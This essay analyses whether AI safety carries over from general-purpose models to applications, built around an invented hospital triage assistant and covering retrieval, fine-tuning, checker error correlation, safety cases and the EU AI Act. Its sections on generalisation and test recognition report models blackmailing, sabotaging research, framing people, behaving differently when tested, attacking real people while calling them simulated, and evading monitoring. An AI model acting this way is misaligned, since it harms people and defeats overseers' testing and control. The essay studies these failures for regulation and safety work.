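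Most of these studies measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, which matters more for some applications than for others. If the triage assistant can output only an urgency label, a patient cannot get weapons advice from it, even if the model no longer refuses such requests. But if it chats with patients, the loss of refusals is a real hazard. Williams and colleagues want model developers to leave a safety margin for the effects modifications might have, and these results suggest that the margin has to account for changes made by well-meaning customers as well as malicious ones.

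In the worked example from the game, suppose only half of the model's safety survives adaptation. A safety floor of 0.5 for the model then gives a final safety of 0.5, compared with 0.75 under full carry-over. The floor also eliminates the model developer's profit, because buyers pay for the safety of the final product and half of the developer's safety work doesn't reach it.

### Harmless documents can make a model less safe

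Many application developers leave the model unchanged and give it documents to answer from, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The triage company might have its software look up the relevant page of a nursing manual for each patient. Reliable documents often make the answers safer by reducing plain factual errors.

Giving a model documents to draw on can make its answers to harmful requests less safe. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), a study from the financial data company Bloomberg, tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions. Each model answered the questions once on its own and once with five paragraphs from Wikipedia, and another AI model judged the answers. Eight models gave many more unsafe answers when they had the paragraphs.

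| Model | Unsafe answers without documents | With harmless documents | With at least one harmful document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |

Harmful documents explain only a little of this. About 5% of the sets of paragraphs contained a harmful answer, and 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came when all five paragraphs were harmless. Even one paragraph could change a model's behaviour, and more paragraphs generally made it worse. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers in 7 of the study's 16 risk categories without documents and in all 16 with them.

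An and colleagues examined a sample of these answers and found that the model sometimes put harmless information to harmful use. For example, it used a text on countering climate change denial to write a speech promoting denial. It also sometimes added its own knowledge, despite instructions to use only the documents. They suspect that safety training teaches a model to refuse direct questions, and that summarising documents is too different a task for that training to carry over.

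The model had refused to reveal the added knowledge when asked directly, but revealed it in a different setting. A model's capabilities therefore seem to carry over to an application more reliably than its refusals. This favours basing model standards on dangerous capabilities rather than on the share of harmful requests refused.

Attacks do not reliably carry over from a model to an application either. Prompts that got past a model's safeguards when it was used alone failed once the model had documents to work from, and attacks redesigned for that setting only partly worked. A model developer's report on attempted attacks can therefore make an application look more or less dangerous than it is.

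The models were from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers thought no assistant should answer any of the questions. The study therefore provides evidence about misuse but little evidence about missed strokes.

Its list of risks was also general. A second Bloomberg study, *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann and colleagues, 2025), drew up a list for finance and tested existing safety filters against it. The filters, which check what goes into a model and what comes out, missed most of the problems. Their makers built them to catch other things, such as hate speech and weapons advice. A confident recommendation to buy a particular share contains no offensive words, and whether it is a problem depends on who is giving it and under what licence. A non-urgent label for a man with a numb arm would also pass a general filter. Nobody has tested the model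 for harms like these, so there is no result to carry over to the application.

### A safer model still tends to make a safer application

The Bloomberg retrieval study also contains the best evidence that safety does carry over. The order of the models, from safest to least safe, was much the same with documents as without. The rank correlation, calculated from the published order, is about 0.83, where 1 would mean no change. With documents, models again gave unsafe answers to many of the questions they had answered unsafely without them. An and colleagues conclude that the safest model without documents will probably be the safest with them.

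With only eleven models, four of them from the Llama family, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.95. The main exception to the pattern was Gemma-7B, which rose from sixth safest without documents to second safest with them. Some of its apparent safety was just failure to do the task, since it also refused 22% of harmless questions and answered fewer than half correctly.

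A ranking is also of limited use to a regulator, because a safety floor sets a level that each model must meet. Suppose the regulator had capped unsafe answers at 1% for the model alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-2-70B, Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B would all have passed, but their rates with harmless documents ranged from 0.7% to 7.9%. Llama-3-70B would have failed, even though its rate with harmless documents was slightly lower than those of two models that passed.

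The ranking is valuable to a buyer, though. The Greek study of emergency patients found large differences between suppliers on the same cases, so an application developer can gain a good deal just by switching to a better model. The developer still has to measure how safe the resulting application is.

### People do worse with a model than the model does alone

Retrieval tests and medical exams do not involve a worried person typing on a phone. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, ran a randomised experiment with 1,298 members of the British public. Each participant read a description of a medical problem, then tried to name a possible cause and choose the right level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some had help from one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used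 whatever they normally would.

| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

The people who used a model did no better than the control group on either measure. Some left out important symptoms, and others got a useful suggestion from the model but did not act on it.

The participants were acting out a scenario, and a person with real chest pain might describe it in more or less detail. Newer models may also be better at asking for missing information. But the most important finding for standards is that neither medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how badly the real people would do. A model developer therefore cannot replace members of the public with a second model playing the patient, even though that is by far the cheapest way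 to test at scale.

The results do not apply directly to the hospital, where a nurse sees each proposal, but they suggest that an application developer can help by having the software ask a nursing guideline's questions, as ALLMTS does. Those questions may reveal a numb arm that the patient forgot to mention.

### How far safety training reaches

Developers cannot train a model on every situation their customers will create. They have to hope that the model will also behave well in new situations, an ability researchers call generalisation.

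In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic placed a model in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The dilemma in an application could be much more ordinary. For example, a triage assistant with a target for waiting times might meet it by labelling more patients non-urgent.

They trained an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on different kinds of examples and measured how often it misbehaved:

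| Training examples | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| The AI behaves well in dilemmas like those in the test | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemma, with good reasons for behaving well | About 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much data | About 1% |
| The AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | About 1% |

The last row is surprising because its examples contained no situation like the test, yet the researchers needed only about a twenty-eighth as much data as in the row above. The model trained on these examples also did best in a broader audit of its behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but did not improve the audit result as much.

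Two models can both score about 1% on a test for blackmail and still behave differently in other situations. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas resembling the test. The model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. To interpret a good score, a regulator would need to know whether the developer had trained the model on something similar.

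Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which should worry application developers in particular because companies routinely give an assistant a name of their own. Another concern for them is that Anthropic had done nearly all of the earlier safety training in plain conversations, which was enough for a chatbot but not for a model that could use tools such as email. Adding descriptions of tools to the training helped substantially, even though the model didn't need the tools for the task.

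Other attempts have been less successful. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI trained three versions of a model about the size of its o4-mini, one on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well, one on as many about AIs behaving badly, and one on neither. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three versions ranked in the expected order. In realistic conversations the first two behaved mostly alike, and on tasks where the model acted as an agent, all three behaved about the same. The two companies' results may not conflict, since OpenAI used a different set of documents and deliberately left out the safety training that usually follows.

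The effect of safety fine-tuning can also depend on earlier training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models given identical safety fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on the documents they had been trained on beforehand. OpenAI has reported broad improvements from rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on one open model but got much weaker results on others.

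The most recent overall judgement comes from inside Anthropic and is pessimistic. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov's results, because those are the best of many attempts. Broad generalisation is possible, but developers cannot assume they have achieved it. In July 2026, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four more failures in frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

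Safety training also has to hold up after a customer trains the model further. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements lasted through Anthropic's own later training. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a separate project, acknowledges that nobody checked whether its gains would persist after extensive training on other tasks. A triage company that fine-tuned a model on nurses' decisions would in effect be testing this on its patients.

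### Models that recognise a test

A safety test predicts how a model will behave in use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Models increasingly notice when they are being tested. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that earlier Claude models mentioned that they might be in a test in 1–3% of Anthropic's audits, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10–15%. According to Anthropic documentation quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, the testing company Apollo Research found no egregious misbehaviour in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. But the model showed so much awareness of being tested that Apollo thought its results were little evidence either way.

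The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government research body that tests models before release. Its paper *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, the highest figure so far.

A model can consider that it is being tested without acting on the thought. Anthropic's narrower measure uses readings from inside the model to judge whether awareness of a test shaped a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Cheema (2026) notes that by this measure, awareness shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed. The audits are too optimistic if awareness made the model more cautious,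 but they could be too pessimistic if it made the model treat harm as unreal and therefore acceptable.

The second possibility is serious because models also make the opposite mistake and take real people for fictional ones. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often wrote in its reasoning, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model appears to think nothing is real.

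A model developer's tests can provide stronger evidence that a model is dangerous than that it is safe, because the model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. For example, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 made no spontaneous attempt to sabotage safety research, but UK AISI said it could not rule out that detecting the test had changed their behaviour.

This problem mostly affects tests of what a model is willing to do. It matters less for triage accuracy, since a model that recognises a written stroke case as a test question has no obvious reason to answer it differently from a real one. Application developers can also run the product on real patients' messages during shadow deployment, an option model developers often lack. A model would find few signs of a test there, because almost everything is real.

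Monitoring a product in use could make up for weak tests beforehand, but monitoring is also becoming harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let overseers catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they expected. Lindsey notes that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Counting how often a model writes that it is being tested may therefore miss some cases where it has noticed a test.

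### A study that could settle more of it

Hacker and Holweg propose that the model developer test the base model on standard benchmarks, and that the company adapting it test the result in the setting where people will use it. They also recommend keeping a copy of the base model. If a triage assistant built on the model mislabels a stroke, engineers can give the same message to the base model and see whether it makes the same mistake.

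Researchers could apply the same idea on a larger scale by putting about 30 general-purpose models with a wide range of safety scores into the same few applications, such as triage, loan assessment and legal advice, with the surrounding software unchanged. They would test each model alone, then with documents, then after fine-tuning, and finally with real users. If the rank correlation were again about 0.83, using 30 models would narrow its plausible range to roughly 0.65 to 0.9. Testing at each stage would also show where safety is lost, which researchers can't learn by comparing only the bare model with the finished product.

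The triage part would need many emergencies, because the differences between good products are small. Researchers would need about 3,200 emergencies for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between one that mislabels 10% of them and one that mislabels 8%. That is 19 months of emergencies at the invented hospital. They could reuse stored cases for all 30 models, but stored cases cannot show how a patient would have answered a follow-up question. To learn that, the researchers would have to recruit people, as Bean and colleagues did for three models, and they might do so for only the best and worst few.

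## Deriving a model's requirement from an application's limit on harm

Once a regulator has decided how much harm an application may do, multiplication gives a matching requirement for the model inside it. An error by the triage model hurts a patient only if the checks miss it and the delay then does damage, so

harm rate = model's error rate × share of errors the checks miss × share of missed errors that do serious harm

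At the invented hospital, the model wrongly labels 200 of 50,000 patients non-urgent. Nurses miss 1 in 5 of these errors, and 1 in 20 of the missed errors ends in serious harm. The product is 4 serious harms per 100,000 consultations, as before. To find out how often the model may err, the regulator runs the calculation backwards:

permitted error rate = limit on harm ÷ (share missed × share harmful)

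### The allowance for the triage model

Take the fixed limit used earlier, one serious harm per 100,000 consultations, and some new invented figures. The application developer has improved its checks, which now miss only 5% of errors. But doctors have reviewed the missed cases and think a tenth of them do serious harm, twice the earlier estimate. The permitted error rate is

0.00001 ÷ (0.05 × 0.1) = 0.002

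or one error in 500 consultations. At the hospital that is 100 errors a year, half the present number. The checks catch 95 of them, and one patient comes to serious harm every two years.

Now suppose the main check is a second language model that tends to miss the same things as the first, and it misses half of the errors. The allowance falls to one error in 5,000 consultations, or 10 a year. The first model's error rate has to be ten times lower, although the patients and the limit on harm are the same.

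A model that errs once in 500 with good checks and a model that errs once in 5,000 with poor checks produce the same harm rate. In Laufer and colleagues' game, each company would prefer the other to do the expensive part of the safety work. A regulator that uses this calculation should therefore set a number for each company as well as for the product.

### How many tests it takes

If a model errs with probability p, the chance that it gets n separate cases right is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. A tester who sees no errors in n cases can therefore be 95% confident that the true error rate is at most 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article for surgeons, credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and warns against assuming that a technique is safe because nothing has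 gone wrong yet.

| What the tester measures | Rate to demonstrate | Error-free consultations needed | Emergencies among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model errors, if checks miss 5% | 1 in 500 | 1,500 | 60 |
| Model errors, if checks miss half | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 | 600 |
| Serious harm to patients | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 12,000 |

Testing the model instead of waiting for injuries cuts the number of cases needed by a factor of 20 or 200. Testing only emergencies, which are 4% of the hospital's patients, reduces the number further, as the last column shows, because the other patients have no emergency to miss. A tester could run the required sixty emergencies in an afternoon using stored cases. This works only if the stored cases resemble real patients, which the evidence on test validity gives some reason to doubt.

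A test that allows no errors is hard to pass. A model with an error rate of exactly 1 in 500 consultations has only a 5% chance of completing 1,500 without an error. A model needs an error rate of about 1 in 14,000 to have a 90% chance. A developer that is less sure of its model could agree in advance to a longer test that allows some errors. One error in about 2,400 consultations gives the same confidence as none in 1,500.

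The shorter test also depends on the other two figures, which have to be measured. If the hospital sees 100 model errors in a year and the checks miss 5, the true share missed could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. If 10 of 100 missed errors in a larger study do serious harm, the true share that do could be from 5% to 18%. A cautious regulator that used the top of both ranges would allow the model only one error in about 2,000 consultations, which is four times as strict as the requirement based on the measured shares of 5% and 10%.

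*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that multiplying several cautious bounds compounds their pessimism. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, add that such bounds can backfire in later decisions. They prefer to start from an honest estimate based on everything already known and update it with the test results.

### When the checker makes the same mistakes

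The share of errors that a checker misses depends on how much its mistakes overlap with the model's, and a checker's own accuracy does not reveal this. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two models are wrong together:

joint error rate = p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + ρ√(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)) √(p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>))

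Here p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the two models' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is zero if the errors are independent. With error rates of 10% and 5%, both models err on 0.5% of cases if the errors are independent, and on 5% if the second model errs only where the first does. If the first model is the one being checked and the second is the checker, the checker misses 5% of the first model's errors when the errors are independent and 50% when they overlap this way.

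When model errors are rare, even a low correlation does a lot of damage. If the triage model errs once in 500 consultations and the checker is wrong 5% of the time, a correlation of only 0.09 raises the share missed from 5% to 50%. (At these rates the correlation cannot exceed about 0.2, because one kind of error is so much rarer than the other.)

Buying the checker from a different company may reduce shared errors, but perhaps only slightly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer. It also found more overlap between more accurate models, so upgrading both models may leave fewer errors but make the checker more likely to miss those that remain. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims and found that pairing different families helped very little. With one way of reading the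 models' internal states, it cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was still 8.9%, against 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another, that share rose slightly.

Adding more checkers helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges carried about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one item in the whole test. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and every model failed the same 17. The correlations between pairs of models predicted less than half as many shared failures. Results on maths problems may not carry over to stroke symptoms, and 17 is a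 small number, but a company evidently cannot work out how often all its checkers will fail by comparing them two at a time, so it has to count the cases that all of them get wrong.

A second pass by the same model is the cheapest check, but it may be the worst. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measured how often models fail to correct errors in their own output that they have the knowledge to catch, and reported an average of 64.5%, with 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The models reacted much more to errors that appeared to come from someone else, so an application developer who must reuse one model should at least present the first label as another system's work.

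Gorbett and colleagues show how to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The triage company could ask both models to judge two opposite statements about each patient, such as "this patient needs care within the hour" and "this patient can safely wait longer than an hour". A model that accepts both statements is wrong about one of them, so if the two models do this for the same patient, they share an error. Counting these cases gives a minimum number of shared errors, and the company can do it on live patients. The count would miss the worst case, in which both models answer consistently but wrongly that a man having a stroke can wait.

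Nurses make different mistakes from a language model, but they see the model's answer before they decide. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. If nurses missed the same share of the triage model's errors as the very experienced radiologists did, the model could err only about once in 5,500 consultations. The experimenters made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong, far more than a usable product would, and it is hard to say whether people would be more or less alert if errors were rarer.

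Human review can also work well. *For the record*, a paper on software that writes clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But omissions are particularly hard to spot, according to the same paper, because the reader has to notice that something is missing. A non-urgent label on a patient whose numb arm went unrecorded is an error of this kind. A hospital could have nurses write down their own label before seeing the assistant's, which would make the check more independent but take up much of the time the assistant saves.

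### One model in many applications

The same limit on harm gives very different allowances for different uses. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Application | Errors the checks miss | Missed errors that do serious harm | Model may err once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage with independent checks | 5% | 1 in 10 | 500 uses |
| Triage sent straight to the patient | 100% | 1 in 10 | 10,000 uses |
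| Discharge summaries that a doctor reads | 20% | 1 in 50 | 400 uses |
| Grammar checker | 100% | 1 in 1,000,000 | No limit |

A grammar checker that was wrong every time would still meet the limit. If the regulator wants a single error rate for the model that suits every use, the strictest use determines it, and the model's developer must reach one error in 10,000 because of a phone app that has no nurse. A better rule might hold the model to one in 500 and require the app's developer to add checks that catch 95% of errors, since that company chose to remove the nurse.

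The requirement also has to name a task, because some errors, such as misjudging a stroke, do more harm than others, such as misplacing a comma. A regulator could probably set such requirements for a few common and dangerous tasks, but not for everything people use a model for.

An average rate also doesn't show the danger of many hospitals relying on the same model. The 500 hospitals in the earlier example handle 25 million consultations a year, and the limit permits 250 serious harms in that time, or about five a week across all of them if spread evenly. But if a faulty update made errors ten times as common, more than 200 patients could come to serious harm in a month. Switching to a rival product built on the same model would not make a hospital any safer.

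For this reason, a regulator may want a separate limit on how much harm one fault can do before somebody stops it. Releasing each update to 25 hospitals first would help. In a month, those hospitals would see about 104,000 patients, and the model would make about 200 errors at the permitted rate. If the rate rose tenfold, it would make about 2,000, and the increase would show up within days, mostly in the nurses' corrections.

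### How other industries certify parts

Makers of car parts, smart-card chips and aircraft have long had to show that their products are safe before they know everything customers will do with them. In each industry, the maker states the conditions under which its product is safe, and the company that uses the product has to check that those conditions are met.

| | What the maker promises | What it assumes | What the integrator must check |
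|---|---|---|---|
| Car part | The part meets safety requirements its maker expects a car to have | How the car will use the part and respond if it fails | Whether each assumption is true of this car |
| Smart-card chip | The chip resists specified attacks | The card's software follows the chip maker's security guidance | Whether the software does so, and whether the finished card resists attack |
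| Aircraft that another company modifies | The original design met the rules when regulators certified it | The aircraft stays as designed and within its limits | Whether the change and everything it affects meet the rules, and whether it conflicts with earlier changes |

The car industry calls such a part a "safety element out of context", a term from ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. A chip company might assume that a separate circuit will restart its processor if the processor hangs. A carmaker without that circuit has to add one, find another safeguard or ask for a different part. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) explains that companies must still integrate parts that use machine learning with the car's other components and test them together.

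ISO 26262 sets numerical failure targets only for random hardware faults, such as a worn-out memory cell. For software it relies on careful development, since a bug is a design mistake that causes the same failure whenever the same conditions arise. A language model's errors also come from how its developer built it, but in practice they can only be measured as rates. So the method of writing down assumptions is easier to apply to AI than the arithmetic is.

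Smart cards have the most detailed rules for dividing the work. A bank card combines a chip from one company with software from another, and laboratories test both under Common Criteria, an international standard for the security of IT products. Under the procedure in the Joint Interpretation Library's *Composite product evaluation and certification* (2024), a lab tests the chip first. A lab that later tests the finished card can reuse those results, but normally only if the chip's assurance level is at least as high as the card's. The software developer receives the chip's security specification, its guidance and the certification report. A separate report on the chip's evaluation may contain trade secrets, so it goes only to the lab testing the card and the certification body.

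A similar arrangement would suit a start-up that builds on a general-purpose model. The model developer could show its detailed test results to whoever assesses the triage assistant without giving them to every customer. Information should also travel the other way. SOGIS's *ETR for composite evaluation* (2015), the template for the sensitive report, requires the lab that tests the finished card to tell the chip's certifier about any weakness it finds in the chip. A hospital that discovers that the model makes mistakes on misspelled messages has no comparable duty, though the information would help every other hospital.

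Fine-tuning a model is most like modifying an aircraft. When a company changes another company's certified design, US rules generally let the unaffected areas stay under the older requirements, and engineers can usually trace which systems a new door or radio affects. Nobody can yet reliably trace what fine-tuning affects in a model, so a company that fine-tunes one cannot safely assume that any of the original test results still hold.

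New software on Boeing's 737 MAX could push the aircraft's nose down on the reading of a single sensor. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it within seconds. In crashes in 2018 and 2019 the crews could not regain control, and 346 people died. In terms of the triage calculation, Boeing had badly underestimated the share of errors that the human check would miss.

### Safety cases in layers

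In a safety case, a company argues that its product is safe enough for a stated use and setting, and backs each claim with evidence. In a layered safety case, the argument for the whole product depends on separate arguments for its parts.

For the triage assistant, the model developer might claim that a named version mislabels at most one consultation in 500 for adult patients who write in English, provided nobody has fine-tuned it. The application developer would claim that its checks miss at most 5% of that version's errors, provided a nurse has two minutes for each patient. The hospital would show that its nurses have that time. Each organisation makes the claim it can test, and a false condition in any of the claims undermines the conclusion. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* has a category for claims like these, which hold only under specific constraints.

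In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) propose a framework of this general type, with BIG standing for balanced, integrated and grounded. They make the argument about an AI model part of a wider argument about the whole system and the setting in which people use it, and they weigh safety alongside concerns such as privacy and fairness. This suits triage, because a model's accuracy means little unless we know what the nurses do with its answers.

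An application developer may not be able to obtain the model's part of such a case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, using an imaginary company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work beside people and wants an AI agent to write the robots' software. Google DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 model could not cause severe harm by scheming (secretly working against its users), and the team asked whether RobotCorp could reuse it.

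RobotCorp could not rely on DeepMind's safety argument, for three reasons. The argument covered use inside Google and relied partly on Google's own oversight, which a customer does not get with the model. "Severe harm" appeared to mean more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted losses below $10 million. Reviewers had also found unresolved gaps in the argument. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers supply customers with component safety cases that state the conditions of safe use, the known ways the model fails and the exact configuration the evidence covers. Frontier developers do not currently provide these, so each customer has to build its own argument almost from nothing.

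In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object to dividing a safety argument into separate cases for stages such as pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the others. They also think AI developers rely too much on tests just before release. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, not because they failed to crash in tests. The same criticism applies to the rule of three, which doesn't explain why a model made no errors. A model developer could strengthen its claim by showing, for example, that it trained the model on badly spelled medical messages after learning that spelling affected the model's answers.

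The two positions are compatible if the model developer writes its safety case to be used as part of the customer's, as a chip maker does. But the practice is new, and a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* described adoption of safety cases as limited and their suitability for general-purpose AI as contested.

### When the model changes without notice

The textbook extract O'Reilly's *Case Summary* states that the rule of three requires separate cases with a constant probability of error. A model developer that updates its model without telling customers breaks the second condition. The hospital sees 1,500 patients in 11 days but takes almost four months to see 15,000. If a new version arrives every three months, the stricter requirement can never be verified on live patients before the evidence is out of date. Stored cases solve part of the problem, because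 the application developer can rerun them overnight.

The update may also change how well the checks work, which is easier to overlook. Suppose a new version halves the model's errors to one in 1,000, but the remaining errors are subtler and the checks now miss 15% of them instead of 5%. The harm rate rises to 1.5 per 100,000 consultations, which is over the application's limit even though the model has improved on every benchmark.

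Application developers therefore need to know which version of the model they are using, and to recheck the whole product when it changes. Barrett and colleagues' RobotCorp case was valid for three months and required the company to revalidate the agent after any model update before it could add code again. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask how long a case stays valid and why, since the developer is working on abilities that could undermine it. It also recommends that the case state what behaviour would show it no longer holds.

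Smart-card labs can reuse a chip's evaluation for at most 18 months, and certifiers can demand a new assessment sooner if attack methods improve. That limit would be far too long for a general-purpose model that changes several times a year, but the rule about new attacks would work well unchanged.

### When users try to cause errors

Attackers choose their messages deliberately. Suppose one phrasing in a million gets a model to help with a weapon. A test of 300,000 random requests would have a 74% chance of missing it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. Repeated attempts can also defeat safeguards that look strong. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through.

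Triage has a milder version of the problem. Patients who are tired of waiting may learn that mentioning chest pain moves them up the queue. The harm calculation counts only emergencies labeled non-urgent, so it would miss the harm to the patients they move ahead of.

Common Criteria rates attacks by the skill, time and equipment they take, and certifies that a product resists attacks up to a stated level. The composite procedure for smart cards can support claims of resistance to attackers at the highest level, while a separate procedure for what Common Criteria calls "composed" products reaches only a much lower one. Both produce a judgement about effort, which a regulator cannot multiply by the other two figures to get a harm rate. For deliberate misuse, a model requirement would have to specify how hard experts must work to get past the safeguards, and labs would have to repeat the attempt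 as methods improve.

### When nobody knows the probability

The calculation is no more precise than its least certain figure. Suppose experts think the chance that a dangerous answer leads to a biological attack is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1 billion. The permitted error rate then varies by a factor of 100,000, and a regulator could justify almost any requirement. The Bayesian method that Winkler and colleagues recommend does not help much, because with no past cases its result is mostly the experts' original guess.

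Barrett and colleagues describe how risk management changes as uncertainty grows. When people can foresee what might happen, they can list the possibilities and assign probabilities, as in triage. When they can foresee only the next step, they have to explore, taking a step only if they could recover from a mistake. When they can't foresee even that, they can mainly prepare for bad outcomes.

For a model with poorly understood dangers, exploring could mean releasing it to a few vetted customers, watching what happens and keeping the ability to withdraw it. The developer could be required, for example, to be able to shut off access within an hour, which it cannot do if it has published the model's weights. An auditor can check whether the developer meets this requirement without anyone estimating the probability of harm.

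## How existing laws try to bind both layers

The EU AI Act is the fullest attempt to cover models and applications in one law. It began as a law about applications. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by risk, and the Council and the European Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) recounts. An application's duties depend mostly on its intended purpose, while a model's depend on its capabilities, estimated from training compute. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, still describes the law as rules on "specific uses of AI". Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the law to anyone who puts a system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based.

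Under the Act, a model is a component, and an AI system is something people can use, such as a chatbot. The triage assistant is a system, and the Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. The assistant's developer will therefore have to manage risks, keep records, let people oversee the product and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for which the Act gives no number. The model developer has no duty about triage accuracy, so whether the law binds both companies depends on a few provisions that connect them.

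### What the model developer must pass on

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires model developers to give documentation to companies that want to build on their models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that these companies need to understand a model to integrate it and to meet their own duties under the Act.

An annex lists the minimum contents, including the tasks the developer intends the model for, its acceptable use policy, the format and maximum size of inputs, and the type and origin of the training data. The list does not include safety test results, which developers of the most capable models must document in a separate file for the Commission's AI Office.

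The triage company would therefore learn how long a message the model can read, but perhaps not that misspellings change its medical answers. The company could argue that it is entitled to know this, because the Act also requires the documentation to give a good understanding of the model's limitations. Model providers that signed the Code of Practice have promised to answer such questions, normally within 14 days.

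The developer must keep the documentation up to date for as long as the model is in use. The guidelines treat the developer's own later versions as the same model, so the developer must revise the documentation for each new version. This duty does not require the developer to warn customers before the model changes, and the hospital needs that warning.

Free and open-source models that meet certain conditions are exempt from the documentation duty, unless they pose systemic risk. A start-up that builds on a small open model may therefore have no right to documentation under Article 53.

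### When a company takes on another's duties

The Act calls the company responsible for a product its provider. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, modifies one substantially, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. If the hospital had set up a general office assistant to sort patients instead of buying a triage product, it would have become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties of a manufacturer.

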